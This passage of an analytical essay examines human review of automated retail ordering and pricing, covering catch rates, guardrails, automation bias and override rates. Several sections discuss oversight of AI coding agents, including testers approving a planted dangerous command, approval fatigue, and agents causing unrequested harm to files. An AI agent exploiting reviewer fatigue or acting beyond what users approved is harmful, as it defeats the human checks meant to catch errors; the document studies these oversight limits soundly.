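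Small errors are just as hard to catch when they affect many products at once. If demand falls by a fifth and the system still forecasts 20 cartons instead of 16, no single order looks strange. Alam and colleagues simulated such shifts in Walmart sales data, changing demand for a random 20 percent of products. A detector that compared recent forecast errors with normal ones took 12 days to distinguish a shift from noise, while a combination of four detectors took 4.2 days on average. The data contain 30,490 sales series, one for each product in each store. If a fifth of them each generated an order every night, about 73,000 slightly wrong orders would go out in 12 days, and an exception rule that tests orders one by one might flag none of them.

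A company that tightens its rules has more to review. Sartipi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, tested an Amazon system that looks for overpriced products by comparing them with similar ones. When the system treated a price gap of 30 percent as suspicious, it found 75 percent of the prices that human auditors had judged too high. With a gap of 50 percent it found 38 percent, and with 75 percent it found none. These shares are rough because the test set had only 20 overpriced products. On a separate set of 5,400 popular products, the strictest setting flagged 14.9 percent and the loosest 2.4 percent.

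### From the queue to the cutoff

Flagged cases go into a queue. RELEX, the planning software vendor, says in *Store operations* (2026) that only 2 to 5 percent of items need a human decision. This is a sales argument, but even at that rate, a chain that makes 100,000 decisions a night would have to review 2,000 to 5,000 of them. At five minutes each, 2,000 cases take 167 hours. With two hours between the planning run and the cutoff, the chain would need more than 80 reviewers.

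Since no chain employs that many people, the order of the queue matters almost as much as the rules. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, ranks cases by criteria such as the volume affected, recent bias and the width of the forecast's error range, and shows the planner why each case was flagged. It also warns that a high-volume product isn't necessarily the most important medicine for keeping patients supplied.

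Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, rank cases by a different question, which is whether a planner is likely to improve the order. They trained models on four years of purchase orders at a maker of materials handling equipment. An earlier presentation, Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, sets out the costs. Let *p* be the value of an improvement, *c* the cost of the planner's time, and *s* the average harm when a planner handles an order without improving it. Review then pays if the probability of an improvement is above

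(*s* + *c*) / (*p* + *s*).

If an improvement is worth $200, time is worth $6 and the average harm is $4, the threshold is about 5 percent, so it makes sense to show planners many orders that need no change.

In the published study, the method automated about 84 percent of orders and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation. Random automation at that rate would keep about 16 percent of the improvements, so the method seems to keep about half. In the earlier version, planners changed 5.9 percent of the orders they still received, and 47 percent of those changes were improvements. Planners therefore improved fewer than 3 percent of the orders that the method selected for their review. The models also learn from planners' past corrections, so they are unlikely to select a kind of error that planners have never noticed.

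A reviewer must then act before the cutoff, the point after which the company can no longer recall the decision. In software such as AWS's, it is easiest to stop an order before its scheduled export to the purchasing system. For a while afterward, a buyer may still be able to cancel by phoning the supplier, but once the goods are on a truck, the company has to take them or pay. Prices have no fixed cutoff, although every sale at a wrong price is final. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan, Shaabani and colleagues, 2019) notes that a wrong price on a digital product, such as a code for a computer game, can cause large losses within minutes.

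This account of Walmart's online shop is several years old, but few others report what happened to the alerts awaiting review. The shop made more than a million price updates a day. One part of the system checked new prices and blocked the riskiest before they went live. The blocks took effect even though staff did not review these alerts thoroughly. Another part checked the current prices of the whole catalogue once a day and sent the most serious cases to a support team with a fixed daily capacity. In two months, this daily check generated 5,205 alerts, of which 1,625 (31 percent) were resolved. Review typically took one to two weeks, and because these prices were already live, it could only correct errors after they had taken effect.

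The reviewers and the designers also disagreed about what counted as an error. The reviewers marked 756 of the resolved alerts as false alarms. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues rechecked 100 of them, they found about 49 percent were real problems, often a wrong competitor price in the data that had not yet affected Walmart's own price.

### The catch rate

The share of seriously wrong decisions that people stop before they take effect is the catch rate. It is the product of the three stages:

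catch rate = share of errors flagged × share of flagged cases reviewed × share of reviewed errors recognised

Suppose a company makes 100,000 automatic decisions a night, of which 200 are seriously wrong. Its exception rules flag 2,000 decisions, including 140 of the wrong ones. Staff have time to review 400 of these and pick them at random, so they see about 28 of the errors. They recognise half of those, so the catch rate is 70% × 20% × 50% = 7%, or about 14 of the 200 errors. The other 186 or so take effect, although staff had the formal right to veto any of the 100,000 decisions.

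| Change to the example | Errors flagged | Flagged errors reviewed | Errors stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 28 | 14 | 7% |
| Reviewers recognise every error they see | 140 | 28 | 28 | 14% |
| Better ranking puts 100 errors among the 400 reviewed | 140 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| Staff review all 2,000 flagged decisions | 140 | 140 | 70 | 35% |
| Looser rules flag 10,000 decisions, with 190 errors | 190 | about 8 | about 4 | 2% |

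In the last row, looser rules flag nearly all the errors, but staff see fewer of them because they still review only 400 flagged cases at random. If the flagged cases are ranked, reviewers see a larger share of the flagged errors than of the flagged cases, so the formula's middle factor has to be the share of flagged errors reviewed. The last factor is also unlikely to stay at 50 percent, because people who review long runs of correct decisions are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it adequately.

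The example assumes that flags are only alerts, so the 1,600 unreviewed cases go ahead at the cutoff. Holding them instead would also stop the 112 errors among them, but it would delay 1,488 correct orders and leave some shelves empty. That gives a company a strong reason to let holds expire or to classify fewer alerts as critical. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the system down, pause its less important work or add reviewers, although a supermarket can't slow down its milk orders by much.

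A company can't easily calculate its catch rate, because it doesn't know how many errors it never flagged. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could not measure that rate at Walmart for this reason. The company in the example would have a record of 400 reviews and 14 corrections, which could be mistaken for evidence that the veto works.

### Guardrails as automatic discounting

Guardrails work without anyone reading a queue. A cap on order size automatically limits the system's orders, much as the cautious planner did by habit, but it treats small and large surprises differently. If the expected order is 100 chairs and the cap is 200, the cap leaves any order up to 200 unchanged and cuts larger ones to 200, while the planner always orders halfway between 100 and the system's figure.

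| System's order | Planner who goes halfway | System with a cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 125 | 150 |
| 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 200 |

In the earlier formula, the cap gives the system's figure a weight of 1 for the small surprise, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.11 for the largest. It avoids the small adjustments that did little good in the company records, and it limits the effect of a data error better than averaging does. If the television programme does feature the chair and 300 customers want one, the shop loses 100 sales because of the cap. A planner who knew about the programme could have ordered 300, but only if someone had the authority to lift the cap before the cutoff.

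A cap on each order may only delay an error. Suppose the cap is 200 chairs and the system wrongly sets a target stock of 1,000. It orders 200 each night, and if few are sold in between, the shop has all 1,000 on hand or on order after five nights. To prevent this, the company has to cap the total stock as well.

Limits on price changes likewise hold back correct decisions as well as mistakes. If prices can change by at most 10 percent a week, a system cutting a $100 coat to $70 can't reach that price until the fourth week. If the cut is a mistake, staff have three weeks to notice it, though each weekly cut is too small to trigger a rule that compares prices with recent history. If the cut is right and the season has five weeks left, the shop charges too much for most of that time and may be left with unsold coats. A 50 percent limit on discounts keeps a television from selling for almost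 nothing because of a misplaced decimal point, but it also keeps a bakery from clearing bread at 80 percent off just before closing.

Some systems involve a person when an automatic decision breaks a limit. *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing* (2025) describes a design for subscription prices in which a violated limit triggers a fallback price and a ticket that needs a manager's approval. An unexpected but correct price can then still take effect, provided the manager reads the ticket in time.

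How much a guardrail should hold back depends on how far the system tends to overshoot. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, works this out for a manufacturer's list prices, assuming that lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the best price. If the system recommends a 10 percent increase and the best increase is 4 percent, making the full change is worse than leaving the price alone, because it misses the best price by 6 points instead of 4. If the best increase is 6 percent, the full change is better than none. Over many recommendations, making the full changes is better than making none when the slope relating the best change to the recommended one is above one half. Under the same assumption, a 5 percent cap would be better than either option in the first case, since it misses the best price by only one point.

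Cadahia Delgado also tested a stricter guard in simulated markets, which blocked a price change entirely unless the evidence for it passed a series of checks. In one market it reduced the probability of a harmful change from 9.9 to 0.2 percent, and in another from 35.7 to 3.6 percent. But it also blocked changes for 52 and 87 percent of the products whose data were good enough to act on, and in both markets it lost more money than a system that always acted. In the second market, changing prices just as rarely but at random would have reduced the probability of harm to 5.0 percent, so most of the protection there came from rarely changing prices.

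## How well people review when they seldom intervene

The catch-rate example assumed that reviewers recognise half of the errors they see. That share can fall after a company switches to automatic mode, for several reasons. Planners may approve an order simply because the system produced it (automation bias). Their attention may fade over a long queue in which nearly every order is correct. After a year or two without placing orders themselves, they may no longer know what a normal week of sales looks like.

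Automation bias can affect even the first order a planner reviews in the morning. Shorter shifts won't help a planner who has lost touch with the market, because a break restores attention but not market knowledge.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise the central irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening, and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

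Software takes over the routine cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones. But people learn to handle difficult cases partly by doing routine ones. A buyer who orders orange juice every day knows that the store usually needs about 90 cartons, and fewer when the school across the road is closed. If the system places the routine orders and shows the buyer only an unusual one, such as an order for 230 cartons, the buyer has to judge it without recent practice.

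The argument implies that reviewers can get worse as the system improves. Planners stay in the habit of checking if the system makes two serious mistakes a day, but they have little reason to look if it makes two a year. The company may still be better off. If seriously wrong orders fall from 200 to 50 a night while the share that reviewers stop falls from 50 to 10 percent, the number that get through drops from 100 to 45.

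### Automation bias

Planners often discount the system's forecasts too much, but they can also trust them too much. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, participants relied too heavily on the algorithm even though they had useful information of their own. Automation bias can also affect orders that a planner never opens, if the planner assumes an order is fine because no exception rule flagged it.

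*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants did military command-and-control tasks, first alone and then with automated support of varying reliability. The more reliable the automation, the more their accuracy suffered when it failed. Accuracy fell further when the software automated the decision than when it automated only the information. If the same holds in planning, planners who see a forecast and a stock figure and work out the order themselves will notice more errors than planners who see a finished order. Participants also did poorly the first time the automation failed, though people might improve with experience. In a company where serious errors are rare, however, each one may be the first of its kind that a planner has seen.

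A larger and more recent experiment comes from software development. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands one at a time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the dangerous command.

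Fatigue can't explain most of these misses, because even early in a session testers rejected only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. Automation bias is a likely cause, but some testers may not have understood the commands, and none of them had their own work at risk. To isolate the bias, the study would have needed a second group that judged the same commands when no AI system had proposed them.

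Companies often try to help reviewers by explaining recommendations. But in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct (cited in Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026, *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*). A display that attributes half of a forecast to warm weather may help a planner spot a wrong input, but it may also make a wrong forecast more convincing.

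### Attention when nearly everything is correct

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Testers in the experiment rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click without reading will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making an automated check the default in place of manual approval.

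That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding human approval would have raised the total to only 943. A planner has a better chance of adding something, because these commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a wrong order often looks normal to anyone who hasn't heard that a promotion was cancelled.

If reviewers' attention declines with each case, a company can make them less effective by sending them more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose a strict exception rule sends a planner 50 orders, 10 of them wrong, and a loose rule sends 500, 14 of them wrong. The planner reviews every order, but recognises half the errors in the short queue and only a quarter of those in the long one. They would then stop 5 errors under the strict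 rule and 3 or 4 under the loose one. Ranking the long queue by risk would help, because the planner would see the orders most likely to be wrong while still fresh.

Some people respond to long queues by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, much as an order screen may show "96 cartons" without giving a reason.

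Attention can also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, writing 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved the code in 30.1 percent of their earlier reviews and 36.8 percent of their later ones. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

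Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers check less because earlier code turned out fine. They acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study, and that better code would also raise approvals. But they rely too heavily on the drop in comments, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on, however carefully they read. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the code may have spent most of that time waiting.

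Checking somewhat less is sensible when a system improves. If a careful review costs $5 of a planner's time and has a 50 percent chance of catching an error that would cost $1,000, it pays only when more than 1 percent of orders are wrong. But planners estimate the error rate from the errors they find. Suppose 2 percent of orders are wrong. A planner who catches half of the errors finds one in every 100 orders. A careless planner who catches a tenth of them finds one in every 500 and may conclude that errors are too rare to justify careful review.

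Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in AI systems trained on users' approvals. When a tired reviewer approves a bad decision, it enters the training data as a good one. The same could happen to the models that Imdahl and colleagues built to choose which orders planners should see, since these learn from planners' past corrections. Careless approvals would lead the models to send planners fewer of the orders that need attention.

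### Skill and knowledge of the market

A planner who stops placing orders gradually loses an independent view of what each order should be. When a planner discounts a surprising order, they move it toward the figure they expected. If that expectation comes only from the system's own orders, it will match the new order, and even a planner who distrusts the software will approve it unchanged. The planner would still notice a jump from 100 chairs to 1,000, because it differs so much from last week's order. But if a wrong stock record has kept orders too low for a month, the low orders will seem normal to the planner.

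Most of the evidence for loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues review comes from other kinds of work. One study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a buyer can still judge a juice order. Research on software developers is more relevant. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents trusted the agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also relied on the agent too heavily when the programming language was new to them, as a planner might in an unfamiliar product category. These findings show dependence on the software but not a loss of skill over time. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people without the software, before and after a long period of using it.

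Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate search results themselves, whereas agents take actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Planners also get slower feedback. A bad search result is obvious within seconds, but a planner may learn that an order was wrong only weeks later, or never, if the shelf ran empty and customers went elsewhere.

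Even immediate feedback may not have a lasting effect. Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch was a strike, and a camera system then upholds or overturns it. Lee and colleagues found that after a reversal, umpires adjusted their later calls near the same edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. If planners are similar, hearing about one bad order a month won't keep their judgement accurate.

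Working alongside a machine doesn't necessarily make people worse, however. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied professional tennis before and after players gained the right to have a camera system, Hawk-Eye, check line calls. Here the machine corrects the person, the reverse of a human veto. The researchers compared the original calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it, and found no sign that officials took less care when a machine could fix their mistakes. On balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

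The kind of error did change. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 mm in. Reversing an "out" call is awkward because the call has already stopped play and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and the shift is smaller and much less certain when Almog and colleagues compare only tournaments they observed both with and without review.

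The officials still judged every close ball, and a whole stadium could see when a challenge succeeded. A planner whose system acts automatically has neither that practice nor that public scrutiny, so the reassuring result on accuracy may not apply. The change in the kind of error probably does apply, since buyers may also be blamed more for one kind of mistake than for the other.

### From approving each step to monitoring

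People may also stop approving each action because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

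Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would presumably interrupt less. The company adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the change may be people choosing the settings they prefer, since the product starts everyone with manual approval by default.

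Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors caught. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 percent from users who already had enough help to continue alone. A turn can also contain many actions. If automatic approval lets the average turn grow from 5 actions to 20, interruptions can rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns while falling from one per 100 actions to fewer than one per 200.

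Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less looks like a reasonable response to a better tool. Overall, the usage data suggest a sensible change in how people review more than simple neglect, although they don't show whether users catch as many errors as before. The fall in rejections from 17 to 5 percent within a session is harder to defend, because the commands were just as dangerous at the end as at the beginning.

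Anthropic later compared supervision methods in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The comparison is less clear than it looks because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

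Monitoring suits programming because people can test the result before they release it. Planners can't test an order in the same way, and they can't watch 100,000 orders go out overnight and interrupt at the first suspicious one. They mostly monitor by checking total spending before the cutoff, and stock levels and empty shelves afterward. Monitoring suits pricing better than ordering because prices are easier to reverse.

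### Whether fewer reviews are better reviews

A company might still hope that planners who review fewer decisions will examine the hard cases better. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software engineering, recommends automating routine checks so that people can concentrate on unclear requirements and on deciding which consequences are acceptable. It also raises Bainbridge's objection that people lose practice when routine work is automated.

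Field evidence suggests that people do better at one task when a machine takes over another. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, ran an experiment in four Singapore supermarkets, where cashiers rotated between ordinary checkouts and ones where a machine took the payment. Cashiers scanned items more than 10 percent faster when they didn't have to collect payment, and the slower cashiers improved most. At the ordinary checkouts, cashiers who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer to collect payment, which suggests that the two tasks compete for the same effort.

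Routine approvals may likewise use up effort that planners need for hard cases. But planners differ from cashiers in that they learn about unusual orders by handling ordinary ones. Scanning is itself routine, and cashiers don't learn it by taking payment. People also don't always put the effort they save into their remaining work. *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs worked on a two-step project. Automating one step made projects finish sooner and more often, but people took longer over their own step when their partner was a robot than when it was another person.

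Claude Code users seem to review large decisions more carefully than small ones. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval and only 3 percent of individual permission requests. But people can reasonably disagree about a plan, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was bad, and the figures don't show how many bad plans users approved.

Anthropic estimates that, among businesses that build on its models, people were involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more often as tasks became harder.

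Baseball is a cleaner example of people choosing a few cases to contest. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 challenges up to late August 2026, and 53.6 percent of them succeeded. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged. People who can contest only a few decisions may therefore choose well and still miss a large share of the errors.

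A convincing test in planning would randomly assign some planners to review only hard orders and others to review routine ones as well, then compare how both groups handle the same hard orders. Researchers would have to count the errors each group stops, because other measures can mislead. In the earlier example, staff reviewed 400 flagged cases containing 28 errors and recognised 14. If the company instead sent them only the 40 most suspicious cases, containing 20 errors, they might recognise 12. The share of reviews that lead to a correction would rise from 3.5 to 30 percent, and the share of errors recognised from 50 to 60 percent, but two more errors would get through. To stop as many as before, staff would have to recognise 70 percent. The company might still accept the two extra errors, because reviewing 360 fewer cases at five minutes each would save 30 hours of work a night.

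The test would also have to run for a long time. In the first few months, planners would still remember the routine products and have more time for the hard ones, so the results would probably look good. The loss of market knowledge might not appear until experienced planners had left and people who had never placed a routine order had taken over.

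## How often people override, and what the rate does and does not show

An override rate is the share of a system's decisions that people change or reject. Companies can calculate it easily because planning software usually stores both its own figure and the final one. Published rates run from 6 percent to more than 80 percent. The lowest comes from a vendor, Afresh, whose *The adherence gap* reports that grocery stores accept 94 percent of its software's order recommendations unchanged.

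*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites the highest override rate, from a 2010 work by Fisher and Raman. A consumer electronics retailer gave its experts an inventory system, and a year later they were overriding it more than 80 percent of the time. The 2023 paper itself studies clearance sales at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, where a program recommends a weekly price for each group of similarly priced products and one manager per country makes the final decision.

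Two other studies report override rates in the middle of the range. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) covers nine hotels that receive price recommendations from an outside firm. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car-parts retailer whose model recommends which parts each store should stock.

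| Setting | Year | Mode | Unit counted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food orders, more than 12,700 store departments | Undated | Advisory | Order recommendations | 6% |
| Room prices, nine hotels | Published 2023 | Advisory | Price changes | 16% |
| Chilled meals and packaged meat, three supermarkets | Published mid-2020s | Advisory | Order proposals | 21% |
| Zara clearance prices, own stores | Winter 2010 | Advisory | Weekly price of a product group | 39% |
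| Zara clearance prices, franchises | Winter 2010 | Advisory | Weekly price of a product group | 54% |
| Car parts, one product category | 2023 or later | Managers may override | Stocking recommendations | 48% |
| Inventory at an electronics retailer | Reported 2010 | Advisory | Recommendations | Over 80% |

The supermarket figure comes from the study of cuts after stockouts. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, staff cut 1,780 of 11,343 proposals and raised 638. The hotel figure covers only rooms whose price had matched the recommendation beforehand, and the figure across all the hotel data is 33.5 percent.

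### What the rate counts

The override rates at these companies don't show whose staff trust software most, because the studies count different things. Suppose a shop's system proposes orders for 100 products five times a week, or 500 proposals in total. If the planner changes one order for each of ten products, the override rate is 2 percent per decision and 10 percent per product. If those ten are bestsellers, they may account for 40 percent of revenue. The rate per product also rises over longer periods, since in a year the planner may change at least one order for nearly every product.

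The override rate in the hotels depends on whether one counts price changes or recommendations. Managers changed the price of a given room for a given night about once every 35 days, and they copied the recommendation in 84 percent of those changes, which gives an override rate of 16 percent. But the recommendation changed about once every seven days, so the system produced about five new recommendations for each price change, and managers ignored more than 80 percent of them.

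The override rate also depends on the period over which orders are compared. Van Donselaar, Gaur, van Woensel and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, used data on 19,417 item-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. If a manager moves ten cases from Saturday's order to Thursday's, that counts as two overrides when orders are compared daily but none when they are compared weekly.

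*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) uses 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer, one for each SKU, store and day. A planner who raises the forecast for one product in 500 stores for a week therefore changes 3,500 forecasts with a single decision.

### What a low rate can mean

Consider three companies whose systems each make 1,000 proposals a day, and whose planners each override 20, all of them wrong.

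| Company | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals that planners recognise | Overrides | Wrong orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Deterred staff | 200 | 150 | 20 | 180 |
| Inattentive staff | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |

All three companies have an override rate of 2 percent. In the second, planners notice 130 other bad orders but let them pass, perhaps because every change requires a written explanation. In the third, planners never notice the other bad orders. An outsider who sees only the rate can't tell which company has the good model.

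The hotels' pricing screen mildly discouraged overrides. A manager could accept a recommendation with one click, but had to open another screen and type in any other price. The hotels were family-run, and pricing took up only a small part of the manager's week. Managers copied the recommendation 95 percent of the time when it had moved by more than 10 percent. One might expect less copying after such large changes if managers were copying recommendations because they had checked them.

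Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which reviewing a recommendation takes time and effort. Managers with little time ignore small changes in the recommendation. A large change gets them to act, but they have no time to work out a different price, so they accept the recommended one. When managers set a price by hand, they moved it on average by only about 0.7 percent for every 1 percent that the system recommended. The researchers infer that managers expected the algorithm to exaggerate. They estimate that it did overstate changes by about a fifth, which would prompt busy managers to update their prices. Managers who accept the recommended price pass the exaggeration on to guests.

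They also estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the loss from wrong prices by 1 to 2 percent compared with never changing prices. Full automation would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often. These estimates come from a fitted model, not a trial, but they suggest that the costliest way managers overrode the system at these hotels was by not acting on its recommendations.

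A heavier workload doesn't consistently raise or lower the override rate. At Zara, managers of the company's own stores departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set. Under the same conditions, franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow them more often.

Afresh advises grocers to treat rising acceptance of recommendations as an early sign of better financial results. That may hold when staff check what they accept, but acceptance would also rise if they began accepting recommendations without reading them.

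### What a high rate can mean

Zara's managers had good reasons to follow the program. It had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent in a pilot, and their pay depended on revenue. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the managers largely kept to the older rule they were used to. Under that rule, they cut a price when the stock would outlast the clearance period at its current rate of sale, or when they wanted to merge two price groups and have fewer prices to set. In a common type of override, the program recommended no change and the manager marked the product down anyway.

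Zara later added to the screen the revenue measure that the program was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. It then added a reference point to help managers interpret the measure. With both in place, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often. The improvement came from the display, not from a better pricing algorithm, so the confusing screen accounted for some of the original overrides.

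In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found similar reluctance in a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business. Workers became more willing to follow advice on which products to offer once the algorithm incorporated their own forecasts. Their earlier reluctance looks like stubbornness, but their forecasts may also have improved the advice.

People may even override most where the system is best. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the field experiment on store ordering, found that managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise. The researchers think that managers trust themselves with easy products and turn to the system for hard ones. Where this happens, a company that used override rates to find its worst forecasts would find its best ones instead.

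In other cases, the staff are right and the data are wrong. Afresh gives the example of a produce manager who orders 6 cases of strawberries when the system recommends 14. The system has 4 cases on record, but the back room holds 9. Correcting that error alone would reduce the recommended order to 9. The strawberries in the back room are also soft and will last two days instead of five, and the system has counted last week's discount sales as ordinary demand. All of this appears in the log as a single override. Afresh sells software designed to cope with poor data, so it has a reason to blame data for overrides.

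The system may also leave out work that staff have to do. Van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the store managers who moved orders to quieter days improved on the system, which ignored the work of handling deliveries in the store. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar stock levels.

At the car-parts retailer, two groups of stores had similar override rates for different reasons. For company-owned stores, only 7 percent of managers' overrides were rejections of a part the model recommended stocking. For independent stores, the figure was 37 percent, because the owners wanted to save cash and thought the model was a sales ploy. These overrides led to worse stocking decisions.

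The retailer's managers also intervened often but missed many of the model's mistakes. They overrode 48 percent of recommendations, and in 38 percent of all decisions the override was probably unjustified. That leaves about 10 percent in which they were right to intervene. In roughly another 10 percent, they accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved. They therefore seem to have caught only about half of the cases that needed an override.

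### The outcome nobody sees

These judgements about right and wrong overrides have to rely partly on estimates, because a store that doesn't stock a part has no sales to show whether the part would have sold. Most vetoes have the same problem. If a planner cuts an order from 300 chairs to 200 and the shop sells 120, the cut was right, but if all 200 sell, nobody knows whether the shop would have sold 210 or 300. When a manager rejects a price, nobody sees what customers would have bought at that price.

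Planners therefore get one-sided evidence. They see the bad orders that they approved, but not the good ones that they refused.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, work out what a person can learn under these conditions. Their example is a doctor deciding on biopsies, but their model also fits a buyer who decides which parts to stock. The buyer starts with some belief about how likely it is that the machine is better than their own judgement. Each decision then goes as follows:

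1. The machine recommends stocking the part or leaving it out, and the buyer forms an opinion of their own.
2. The buyer combines the two. If they conflict, a buyer who strongly believes in the machine follows it, while one who strongly doubts it follows their own opinion.
3. If the buyer stocks the part, sales reveal whether the machine was right, and the buyer updates the belief by Bayes' rule.
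4. If the buyer leaves the part out, the belief stays as it was.

Suppose a better machine recommends 90 percent of the parts that sell and 10 percent of those that don't, while a worse one recommends 70 percent and 30 percent. When a recommended part sells, the buyer multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 90/70, or about 1.3. When it doesn't sell, the buyer multiplies them by 10/30, or one third, so one failure lowers the odds by a larger factor than four successes raise them.

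Now suppose only 20 of every 100 parts would sell, and the buyer has the better machine and trusts it. It recommends 18 of the 20 good parts and 8 of the 80 bad ones. The 8 failures reduce the buyer's trust more than the 18 successes raise it. The machine also rightly rejected 72 bad parts, but this doesn't offset the failures in the buyer's mind, because no store stocked those parts and the buyer never saw them fail. Eventually the buyer goes back to their own judgement and stocks some parts that the machine advised against. When those fail, the buyer starts to trust the machine again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

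If 70 of every 100 parts would sell, the buyer may end up certain that the worse machine is the better one. It recommends 49 of the parts that would sell and 9 of those that wouldn't, so the buyer sees mostly successes and doesn't see the 21 sellable parts it missed.

While the buyer follows the machine, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per part is

*p* × *h* × ln(0.9/0.7) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × ln(0.1/0.3).

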